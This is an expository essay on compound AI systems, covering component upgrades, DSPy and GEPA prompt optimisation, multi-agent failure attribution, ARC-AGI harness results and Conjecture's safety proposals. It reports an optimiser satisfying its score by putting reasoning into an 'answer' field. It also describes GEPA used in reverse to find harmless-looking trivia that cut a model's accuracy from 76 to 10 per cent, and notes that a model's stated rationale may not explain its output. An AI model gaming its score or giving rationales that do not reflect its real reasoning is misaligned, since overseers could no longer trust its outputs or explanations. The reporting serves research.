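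The formula for distance helps explain the loss on cars. If C is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and one 50 metres away has a disparity of 8. If the network's estimate is one pixel too low, it places the first object at 10.3 metres and the second at 57 metres. Training on distance errors therefore puts the most weight on distant objects, while training on disparity errors weights the two mistakes equally. Within 20 metres, the new network reduced the disparity error from 1.32 to 1.21, but beyond 20 metres the error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2. Most cars in the data are relatively far away, so the car detectors probably received worse information than before, which the decomposition counts as a rise in their upstream error.

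The new network was arguably never better in any sense that mattered to the car detectors. Sculley and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately on different slices of the data, and a team that measured disparity errors by distance would have noticed the loss.

The worse result on pedestrians was harder to foresee. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better. But the detectors were also trained on pedestrians further away, whose points had become noisier. Wu and colleagues think this noise made it harder for Point-RCNN to learn what a pedestrian looks like at any distance. If so, the upstream error fell while the approximation or estimation error rose.

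They checked this by removing all pedestrians beyond 20 metres from the training data. With these noisy examples gone, both detectors did better with the new disparities than with the old ones. Point-RCNN rose from 30.53 to 34.20, and Frustum PointNet from 44.10 to 46.14. Point-RCNN was still slightly below the 34.42 it had scored in the original system. Removing the distant pedestrians identifies the cause of the problem but doesn't solve it, because a real car also has to notice pedestrians more than 20 metres away.

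Every intermediate result in this system is readable. An engineer could have compared the new disparity map with the old one and correctly concluded that the new one was more accurate on average, but would not have learned from this that the detectors were about to get worse.

### Repairing captions by hand

A team that wants to improve a system has to decide which part to work on. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studies this choice in a system that writes captions for pictures. A detector lists words for what it recognises, using a 1,000-word vocabulary. An older, statistical type of language model turns the words into 500 likely captions without access to the picture. A reranker then compares the captions with the picture and picks the best.

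Building a better version of each component would have been expensive, so the researchers paid online workers to simulate one by correcting the existing component's output. Workers added missing words to the detector's list and removed wrong ones. They marked captions from the language model that made no sense or read badly, and the system dropped them. They also chose the best caption from the reranker's top ten. After each repair, the researchers ran the remaining components as usual and had workers rate the final captions. The test used 1,000 pictures, and the full sequence of repairs cost $1,850.

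| Repaired component | Satisfactory captions (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8 |
| Detector | 68.0 |
| Language model | 59.3 |
| Reranker | 73.6 |
| All three | 86.9 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to be the best place to start, but repairing the reranker helped more. The low figure for the language model doesn't show that a more capable one would have been of little use, because workers could delete its captions but not write new ones. Nushi and colleagues recommend a more capable language model, because the existing one failed to make use of some of the detector's improvements.

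They found this by correcting the detector's words for objects and activities separately. Correcting only the objects raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1 per cent, while correcting only the activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1. Given the right activity, the language model sometimes produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed the computer, the language model treated a teddy bear with glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead, so the correction made the caption worse.

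An error also can't always be attributed to a single component. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had suggested the word with a score of only 0.57. The language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. A better decision at any of the three steps might have prevented the mistake.

The researchers did not retrain the later components after each repair, and doing so might have removed some of the harm. Still, the study is a good argument for readable interfaces. Workers could imitate a better detector only because its output was a list of words that they could read and correct. With a single network, the designers would have had no such list and might have kept working on the wrong part.

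### What the remedies cost

Engineers can try to make a new component's output behave like the old one's. Wu and colleagues suggest calibration, which makes a network's reported confidence match how often it is right. A downstream rule that acts only above 80 per cent confidence then means the same thing after an upgrade. Teams can still work largely independently, since each can calibrate its own network if it has enough labelled examples. But two calibrated networks can still make different mistakes, and a downstream component may have adapted to the old network's mistakes.

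A team can also keep the old version running until other teams have tested the new one. Sculley and colleagues recommend such frozen copies, but note that they become outdated and that someone has to maintain several versions at once.

Another approach is to limit how far an update may depart from the version it replaces. *SAT* (2026) applies this to teams of language models, which it trains one after another. It claims a mathematical guarantee of improvement that still holds when one model is replaced, provided that each update stays within a set distance of the previous behaviour. The penalty in the guarantee grows with the sum of the square roots of these distances, so each model has to change less as the team gets larger. These limits make updates safer, but they may prevent a team from adopting a much better method in one step. A company that buys its model from a supplier usually can't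 impose them.

Checks before an upgrade leave teams freer to change components. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a process for screening new versions of components in robots and similar agents by comparing their interface, permissions and behaviour with those of the old version. In a test, it stopped 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 harmless ones. Changes to the interface or permissions were the easiest to catch because they are written down. The six faulty versions it missed scored close to the threshold for acceptance, and the design also relies on later trials and the ability to return to the old version.

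Joint training deals with entanglement most directly. If the car detector's errors also adjust the disparity network, that network learns which of its mistakes affect the detector. But the teams can then no longer work separately. Wu and colleagues list reasons large systems often can't train everything together: a cloud provider may own one of the models, different models may need updates at different times, and some can't pass corrections backwards. One upstream model may also serve hundreds of others with conflicting requirements. Joint training can also make intermediate results harder to read, as when the modules for "find" and "count" began doing each other's work.

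### How driving companies join the parts

The KITTI system consists of separately trained modules. At the other extreme, a single network turns camera images into driving decisions. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, explored this approach with EMMA, a research model that uses camera data to directly produce planned paths, objects and road features. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's researchers reported that EMMA reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computing power for use on the road.

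Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a design for its fleet that lies between purely modular and purely end-to-end systems, and claims significant benefits over both. The components pass each other embeddings, which are vectors that people can't read, and training sends corrections back through all the components. The model also produces structured results that people can read, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Understanding AI concludes that Waymo now trains its driving model end to end, as Tesla does, so the familiar contrast between a modular Waymo and an end-to-end Tesla is out of date.

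The slides in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) list the main components. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Another is a vision-language model that adds information about what a scene means. A third, the "world decoder", produces driving actions and predicts what other road users will do. The components pass both objects and embeddings between them.

This arrangement should reduce the mismatch that Wu and colleagues found, because training can use driving mistakes to correct the network that interprets the sensors. But it makes the list of objects a less complete explanation of how the car drives. If an engineer removed a wrongly detected pedestrian from the list, the planner might still receive the same information through the embeddings. Hybrid concept bottleneck models have this weakness too. Replacing the perception network would also change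 the embeddings, so engineers would probably have to retrain the later components.

Waymo presents its design as a safety advantage. In August 2026, its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). He argued that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car can't start again after a mistake. The concern is reasonable, but Waymo competes with the makers of those systems.

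Waymo's crash record is better evidence that its own system works. Tsui reports that by December 2025 Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver, and had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes in three serious categories than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities. These figures don't show how much the readable objects contributed, because they compare Waymo's cars with human drivers and not with the same cars running a different design.

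### Upgrading a language model in a pipeline

Companies that build on a commercial language model often have to upgrade because the supplier withdraws old versions. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a question-answering product, reports that this happens roughly every 12 months. It describes the model and its prompt as coupled, so a fair test of a new model requires a prompt suited to it.

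Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured this dependence in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They had language models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, and kept the prompts fixed while upgrading the models. With a prompt to give a grade directly, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with human graders from 55.80 to 35.63 per cent. With a prompt to check the passage against a list of questions, the same upgrade raised it from 38.95 to 45.06 per cent. So whether GPT-5 Mini was the better component depended on the prompt used with it. Some model families, including Llama and Gemini Flash Lite, did improve steadily.

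An upgrade can also make a system worse at some questions while raising its average score. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions from three benchmarks to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average rose on all three benchmarks, but the success rate fell reliably on between 5.0 and 8.3 per cent of the questions in each.

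Their instruction-following results are especially relevant to interfaces. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored superficial differences in format. The upgrade would therefore harm a component that requires an exact format but barely affect a more tolerant one.

Both studies tested models alone or with a prompt. The closest evidence for a chain of several steps comes from *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and Kim, 2026). Their customer-service agent calls a language model four times: to rewrite the customer's request, plan a response, choose a tool and write the reply. They replaced one step's output at a time with a stronger model's answer and measured how much the agent's failures decreased. The choice of tool mattered most for all three language models they tried.

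They then added five corrected examples to the prompt for one step. The table shows the change in a failure score that a language model assigned, so negative numbers are improvements:

| Model used for the agent | Examples added to the tool step | Examples added to the rewriting step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32b | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.013 | −0.402 |

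Correcting the step most responsible for failures made two of the three agents worse. For those two agents, the difference between correcting that step and correcting the rewriting step was statistically significant, although the improvement from correcting the rewriting step was not significant by itself. Using a stronger model for the tool step barely changed the failure score, but supplying the right tool every time helped a lot, much as true disparities helped the car detectors.

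Yoon and Kim suggest that later steps adapt to the usual mistakes of earlier ones. This is plausible for networks trained together, but these steps were ready-made language models with different prompts. The five examples, all of serious mix-ups between tools, may instead have pushed the model towards the wrong tools on other requests. Yoon and Kim call their evidence for such adaptation preliminary, and they tested corrections on only one retail benchmark.

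Other work suggests that better parts usually make better systems. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) presents a method that chooses a language model for each step separately, on the assumption that improving one step often improves the system. It reports gains of 5 to 70 per cent over using the same model everywhere. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes a platform that lets teams test a new component on part of the live traffic while the other components stay the same, which cut the time experiments took from weeks to hours. Such a test can show that a better component has made the whole system worse, but only if the team measures the final result as well as the component's own score.

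A set of tests takes effort to build but saves effort later. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time, but only a couple of weeks once it had a collection of test tasks and a guide to rewriting prompts.

Few developers seem to prepare in this way. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined changes that replaced withdrawn models in open-source software on GitHub, and estimates that developers made 82 per cent of these changes after the shutdown date. Some of these programs were probably no longer in use. Only 3 per cent of the changes were in code that already had a layer for switching between models, and developers with such a layer were no more likely to act in time. Only 4.5 per cent of the developers' notes on their changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, though some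 developers may have run tests without mentioning them.

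## DSPy and other programs built from language-model calls

Yoon and Kim's customer-service agent is a language-model program, meaning ordinary code that calls a language model for some of its steps. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), a post on the blog of Berkeley's AI researchers, made an influential case for such systems.

One of their reasons is that building a system around a model can improve results more cheaply than further training. Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of programming contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35 per cent. A system that has the same model write many programs and tests each one might reach 80 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but Google's AlphaCode 2 works this way, generating up to a million programs for a single problem and filtering them. A system can also look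 up facts newer than the model's training data, and base each user's answers only on files that the user is allowed to open. Training can hardly ever guarantee that a model avoids some behaviour, but developers can filter or check its output. They can also spend more on a legal opinion than on a code suggestion.

Zaharia and colleagues report in a blog post that, of the language-model applications examined at Databricks, a software company, 60 per cent looked up documents before answering and 30 per cent used chains of several steps. These figures show that the designs were popular, but don't show whether they worked better. Several of the post's authors also developed DSPy, a framework that the post recommends.

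### Code or model in charge

The post leaves developers with a choice about control. Ordinary code can decide what happens next, or the model can.

At the expenses firm, the code might always read the receipt, apply the rule, and then pay the claim or send it to a manager. Anyone can list the possible paths before the program runs. An agent could instead receive the receipt and a set of tools, and choose which tools to use. It might handle a case the programmers didn't foresee, such as a receipt missing its second page, but people would have to run it to find out what it does.

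A compromise is to let the model write a complete plan before anything runs. A study summarised on *Compound AI System*, a project page from the research laboratory Megagon, compared this with choosing each action after seeing the result of the last, using questions that required several lookups. Planning everything first, and replanning only when something went wrong, was equally accurate and used a third to half as many tokens. A person could also read such a plan and reject it before it runs, although the study's reported results cover only accuracy and tokens. The results also apply to well-defined tasks, which have few surprises to react to.

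### A program that searches twice

Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, introduced the framework because developers were holding their systems together with long prompts found by trial and error. A prompt that suits one model or task often fails with another. In DSPy, the programmer writes a signature, which states a step's inputs and outputs, for example:

question -> answer

DSPy turns the names of these fields into a prompt, so changing "answer" to "search_query" gives a step that writes search queries. A module determines how to call the model. The Predict module prompts the model for the output directly, while ChainOfThought adds a field in which the model writes its reasoning first. An optimiser then adjusts the prompts to raise a score the programmer defines.

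Take the question "How many people lived in 2011 in the archipelago that includes the parish of Curral das Freiras?" A search for the whole sentence may find the parish but not the population of the archipelago. Khattab and colleagues wrote a short program for questions of this kind. In simplified notation it is:

```
write_query  = ChainOfThought("context, question -> search_query")
write_answer = ChainOfThought("context, question -> answer")

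context = nothing
do this twice:
    query = write_query(context, question)
    add the 3 best passages for query to context
answer = write_answer(context, question)
```

A successful run might go as follows:

| Step | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Write a query | the question | "Curral das Freiras parish" |
| Search | that query | three passages, one of which places the parish in Madeira |
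| Write a query | the question and the passages | "Madeira population 2011" |
| Search | that query | three more passages, one with the figure |
| Write the answer | the question and all six passages | the figure |

The code fixes the number of searches at two. DSPy also has a module called ReAct, in which the model decides after each search whether to search again. With GPT-3.5, the fixed program answered 48.7 per cent of development questions correctly after optimisation, while the best ReAct version answered 39.0 per cent. The comparison was uneven because ReAct retrieved one passage per search and the fixed program retrieved three. GPT-3.5 was also much worse than current models at managing its own work.

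### How the optimiser chooses examples

The original DSPy optimisers mostly left the instructions alone and added worked examples to the prompts. For the program above, a typical optimiser would:

1. run the program on training questions and record the input and output of every step
2. keep the runs whose final answer was right
3. turn each of those runs into examples for the query step and the answer step
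4. try different sets of examples in the prompts, score each version on other questions and keep the best.

The training data need only questions and answers, so nobody has to write example search queries. This saves a lot of work, but it has the same weakness that undermined neural module networks. The model might have learned Madeira's population during training and answer correctly even after a useless search. The optimiser would then keep that query as an example to imitate.

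A stricter score reduces the risk. Khattab and colleagues give an example that accepts a run only if the answer is right and appears in a retrieved passage. This condition is a few lines of code that the programmer can read and change. However, a run can meet it even if the model didn't take the answer from the passage.

They tested the optimisers on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and on HotPotQA, whose questions usually need facts from two documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on development questions:

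| Program and prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct answer, no examples | 24.0 | 7.0 |
| GSM8K, direct answer, optimised twice | 64.7 | 37.3 |
| GSM8K, reasoning first, examples written by people | 78.6 | 34.3 |
| GSM8K, reasoning first, optimised | 80.3 | 43.3 |
| HotPotQA, two searches, random examples | 36.9 | 34.7 |
| HotPotQA, two searches, optimised | 48.7 | 42.0 |

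Optimisation took minutes or tens of minutes. The optimised examples were clearly better than random ones, but less clearly better than examples written by people. On the GSM8K test questions, GPT-3.5 scored 72.9 per cent with optimised examples and 72.4 per cent with human-written ones.

The program that jumped from 24.0 to 64.7 per cent had a signature with only two fields, "question" and "answer", and none for reasoning. Khattab and colleagues looked at the optimised prompts and found that the examples put the reasoning in the "answer" field, which explains the jump. The scoring allowed this because it used only the last number in the field. The improvement was real, but "answer" now contained a paragraph. A later component that expected a single number would have failed, even though the programmer had not changed the signature.

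### Rewriting the instructions

Newer optimisers rewrite the instructions themselves. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with the programmer's prompts and runs the program on a few training tasks. It gives a second language model the prompt for one step, a record of what happened and any written feedback, such as a compiler error message. That model suggests a new prompt. If the program does better on the same tasks with the new prompt, GEPA scores it on a larger set and adds it to a pool of candidates.

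GEPA chooses which prompt to build on from the candidates that are best on at least one task, because a prompt that solves one unusual problem may contain advice worth keeping. With an eight-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on four benchmarks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the optimiser always built on the candidate with the highest average.

In a program that answers questions that require two documents, the prompt for the second search was originally one sentence, an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first search. GEPA expanded it to about a page. The new prompt includes a warning against rephrasing the original question, and advice that fits the example above: if the first document covers a small parish but the question is about a wider region, search for the region.

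Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, an optimiser that chooses both instructions and examples, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. These are average scores on six benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.23 | 53.03 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 58.67 |
| GRPO | 48.91 | – |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 65.22 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs of the program on each benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. GRPO still scored higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, with 38 per cent against GEPA's 32. The comparison involved one small model, so it doesn't show that prompts can replace the far larger training runs of the main AI companies. A variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different candidates reduced Qwen's score for following instructions from 36.90 with the original prompts to 28.23.

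The studies of upgrades found that changing models can undo the gains from a prompt. In a language-model program, the programmer can partly remedy this by keeping the signatures and running the optimiser again with the new model. Sometimes this is unnecessary because the old prompts still help. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini.

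Chen, Wang and Chen (2026), in *AdaGEPA*, point out that revising a prompt to correct some errors may weaken behaviour that was already right. GEPA chooses its few training tasks without regard to the current prompt's weaknesses. AdaGEPA replaces at most one of them with a task aimed at a known weakness, and it achieved higher average validation scores on six benchmarks. Replacing the whole set with difficult tasks helped at first but didn't reliably produce a better final prompt.

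### What people can read and change

A programmer can edit the code of a DSPy program as precisely as the expense rule. Changing "twice" to "three times" makes the program search three times. The score is also explicit, but using it to steer the program is less direct than changing code, because the optimiser may satisfy the score in an unexpected way, as it did with the "answer" field.

An optimised prompt is harder to judge. GEPA's prompts are in plain English, so they are much easier to read than a network's weights, and they were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. But a person who understands every sentence of a prompt may still not be able to predict how the model will respond to it.

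Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by running GEPA in reverse, to find additions to a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini worse at AIME problems without contradicting the task or removing any information. GEPA added trivia, including that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76 to 10 per cent. The prompt required the model to finish with its answer in a set format, illustrated with a placeholder. With the trivia added, the model ended most responses with the placeholder instead of its answer. Much of the fall may therefore be a failure of format rather than mathematics, though nobody would have predicted it from reading the trivia.

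If a company keeps its expense limit in an optimised prompt, the next round of optimisation may also reword or remove the limit unless the score penalises mistakes about it. Keeping the limit in code or in one of Schuler and colleagues' seams avoids this.

The log of a run records exactly what passed between the steps. If it contains the query "Madeira population 2011", the search engine received that query. The rationale that ChainOfThought records is less reliable as an explanation of the query. The model writes both in a single call, and the code passes on only the query. Nothing checks that the query follows from the rationale, so the model may write a sensible rationale and then a query that it would have written anyway. DeepEyes did something similar when it described objects that weren't in its crops. One test would be to change the rationale, have the model continue from there and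 see whether the query changes.

Tools that display a system have a related limit. In *Composable Building Blocks for Controllable and Transparent Interactive AI Systems*, Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken (2025) propose showing each component as a block that users can inspect and control. Their prototype predicts heart disease with three models, combines the results and lets a rule override harmful decisions, but they report no test with users. The developer decides which parts of the code appear as blocks, so the diagram may omit something that affects the prediction.

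### Teams of agents

Some language-model programs divide the work among several agents that send each other messages. One agent might plan, another search the web and a third check the result. People can read all the messages because they are in ordinary language, but what the agents should pass to each other is often only loosely defined.

Cemri and colleagues studied the resulting failures in 2025. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they collected more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the three groups into which these fall:

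- **Design:** the task or an agent's role is unclear, or a constraint is missing.
- **Communication:** agents misunderstand each other, pursue conflicting goals or work from different versions of the facts.
- **Checking:** nobody checks the result, or the check is inadequate.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough to remove all of these failures, just as a badly run organisation can fail even with able staff. Clearer instructions may not be enough either. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the study tried defining the agents' roles more clearly and coordinating them better, and found both insufficient.

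A simpler remedy is to use one agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites work from 2026 in which a single agent, given the same tools and documents, often matched or outperformed a team at much lower cost. Dividing a task creates interfaces, and misunderstandings can arise at each one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that a team can fail in ways that none of its members would alone, so testing each agent separately isn't enough.

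Some failures are easy to detect. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework in which a model first recruits a team of agents and has to list them in a set format. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, format errors, which left the program with no final answer, made up 57 per cent of the failures on a set of mathematics problems. Constrained output could probably prevent many of these errors.

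*MAESTRO* (2026) found that 75.17 per cent of the failures in its tests were silent, in that the system finished normally and gave a plausible but unusable response. People discovered the problem only by reading the output. Several language models used to judge the causes of these failures gave different answers.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Suppose the first search in the Madeira example had found a parish with a similar name in the Azores. The second query would then be for the population of the Azores, and the last step would report that figure correctly. The error would show up in the answer, but the first search would have caused it.

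Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the step to blame by asking what would have happened without the mistake. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that step corrected) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause. In the example, that is the first search.

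They collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts spent about 84 hours finding the decisive mistake in 184 cases, or nearly half an hour per case. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their judgements. Sometimes the log was not enough, and they had to visit the websites that an agent had used to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

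Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models. In one method the model saw the whole log at once, in another it saw one step at a time, and in a third it repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the right agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the right step. On Magentic-One, a hand-built system with long logs, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77 per cent. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 didn't solve the problem.

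Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and methods have improved since. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) uses a language model only to turn the log into a sequence of numerical features. A separate program then looks for the step where things changed. This method found the right step more often than the language-model methods on the same collection, and took 79 per cent less time than the fastest of them. *DCFA* (2026) still describes existing methods as often shallow and worse on long logs. It tries to improve them by first mapping which steps depended on which.

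Even a correct diagnosis depends on imagining what would have happened if a step had been corrected. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same definition of a decisive mistake, and lets the later steps continue from the corrected one. Engineers can test this directly if they can replace one step's output and rerun the steps after it. This is an advantage of separate steps, although Yoon and Kim's experiment suggests that the step most responsible for failures may not be the best one to change. A failure can also have several causes that combine, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label per failure.

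### Savings and losses

Dividing a task among models can save money with a small loss of accuracy. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) tested compound systems for detecting objects, answering questions and solving mathematics problems. The systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of single models, and reduced delays by up to 60 per cent and costs by up to 71 per cent.

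Much of the saving is possible because tasks differ in difficulty. On a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, Gravara and colleagues found that a three-billion-parameter Llama model solved 78 per cent, while some of the rest needed models that cost up to a hundred times as much per question. A cascade tries the cheap model first and moves to a more expensive one only if the answer seems inadequate. This works as long as the system can recognise an inadequate answer.

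Separate models also have to wait for one another. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* describes a case at the software company Salesforce in which three idle models had to restart. The slowest took about 150 seconds, but the user waited about 180 because that model had to wait for another's output. Starting all the models as soon as the first was needed reduced the wait to about 65 seconds. Once the models were running, coordinating them added less than 2 per cent to the response time.

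### Sutton's argument

The more fundamental objection is that engineers may be building structure that better models will soon make unnecessary. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that this has happened repeatedly. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. But progress then levels off, and a general method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes their program. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

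Results on GSM8K fit the pattern. In 2023, the best DSPy program for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 46.9 per cent of the test problems. It generated five solutions, compared them and combined several optimised copies of itself. The newer Llama model that Gravara and colleagues tested has less than a quarter as many parameters, and it solved 78 per cent of their sample. The gap is large, although the samples and prompts differed and newer models may have seen similar problems in training.

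Sutton's argument is weaker against some assembled systems than others. He counts search, like learning, among the general methods that benefit from more computing, so a program that generates and tests many solutions is closer to what he recommends than one that gives a model instructions on how a geometer thinks. His argument also concerns performance, and a firm may accept a lower score to have an expense limit it can edit.

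### Two comparisons on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two guesses. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system built from three companies' models. It generates up to 29 solutions, some from a text version of the puzzle, some from a picture and some by writing code. If the early solutions agree, it stops there. Otherwise, it calls GPT-5.2 three times, each time giving the model all the solutions with their reasoning and asking for the best two. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the two grids with the most points become the system's guesses.

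Land's paper lists these results from the official leaderboard of 3 February 2026:

| System | Score (%) | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9 | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2 | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with software by the company Poetiq | 54.0 | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9 | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 45.1 | $77.16 |

The assembled system therefore scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2, the model it relied on most, at about 20 times the cost. Some of that cost came from failed calls that the system had to repeat. The judges were useful because the most common solution to a hard puzzle was often wrong. On the public puzzles, their choices solved seven more test grids than a majority vote would have. Land had first tried a judge that rewarded logically consistent reasoning, but it did badly. Coherent reasoning is weak evidence that an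 answer is right, because a rule can fit all the examples and still be wrong.

Land also found that prescribing how the models should reason made the solutions less varied and the results worse, as Sutton would expect.

The lead lasted only days, until a new version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 per cent later in February. Land had already written that newer models were narrowing the gap, and that the advantage of any fixed assembly over the best model in it would probably shrink.

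The result shows that a company's own system can quickly overtake one that an outsider built from older models. It doesn't show that a single model beat an assembly, because Deep Think may internally generate several solutions and choose among them, as Land's system does. A fairer test of assembly would run Land's code with the model behind Deep Think and compare that with the same model answering once.

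ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, allows a closer comparison of this kind. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing context.

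The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that these results come from two different harnesses and do not show a gain over time. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference came mainly from the software around it. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same harness, and the foundation treats the score from its standard harness as the like-for-like figure. The 99.9 per cent is a result for the model and harness together, and other companies' models might also gain from software designed for them.

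The two scores are good evidence that software outside the model still matters on this benchmark. They are only weak evidence against Sutton, because managing context is a general aid rather than knowledge about a particular game, and a later model may need less of it. The scores also don't show whether the combination was easier to understand. To explain one of Astra's moves, an engineer would need to know what the model wrote, and what the harness had kept in the model's context and dropped from it by then.

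## Conjecture's cognitive software and the constructability proposal

Developers of language-model programs mostly want better answers for less money. Two more ambitious proposals aim to make very capable AI safe by assembling it from parts that people understand. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a London company, to work on AI safety. It planned to build AI out of small programs whose abilities people could predict. In 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon, of the French Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, proposed "constructability", in which language models write an AI in ordinary code and people review the changes. The case for both plans rests mostly on argument, plus one small experiment with pictures of flowers.

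### Reasoning in human steps

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes systems that solve problems the way people do. A chess program of this kind would play well for the same reasons a good human player does. The company wanted to reproduce the steps of human reasoning, not to copy the brain's neurons. Each step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it did what its description said and nothing else.

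The company used "Magic" to mean computation that works although nobody knows how. It accepted that a useful system would need some Magic, but wanted designers to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. It followed the example of the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default. Programmers who need to give up that protection have to mark the code "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look. In the expense system, the network that reads receipts would be marked this way, but the rule about meals would not.

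Conjecture aimed for a system with predictable limits, a more modest goal than a system with good values. It argued that laws and institutions already cope with people because everyone knows roughly what a person can and can't do. If designers could keep an AI within those limits, and know that they had, the same laws and institutions would still work. The company's proposed test was to replace the people in any procedure with emulations and see whether the procedure worked much as before. Bounded systems could then help researchers with the harder problem of aligning AI more capable than people.

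Conjecture kept the technical details private because it thought other companies were racing towards dangerous systems. Outsiders could therefore judge its aims but not its method.

### The 2024 roadmap

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) gave more detail, starting from a difference between AI and other engineering. A software team that doesn't understand its own code eventually can't add anything without breaking something else, so its understanding limits what it can build. But developers can make a neural network more capable by adding data and computing power, without understanding it any better. They also can't test it piece by piece, as programmers test the functions of a program.

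They also argue that trained networks make it easier for companies to avoid responsibility. Suppose a social network's code contained a line that made posts by an ethnic minority less visible. A court could find the line, and the company's records would show who wrote and approved it. If a trained network has the same effect, there is no such line, and the company can blame the algorithm.

The roadmap has five phases, though the company worked on several at once:

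| Phase | Aim | State in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | let people write and run small language-model programs without managing servers and databases | a web platform, tactics.dev, was open to users |
| 2. Language | design a programming language around calls to language models | CTAC, an early proof of concept |
| 3. Horizontal scaling | add many simple abilities while people can still follow the whole | debugging tools, partly developed but not ready for wider release |
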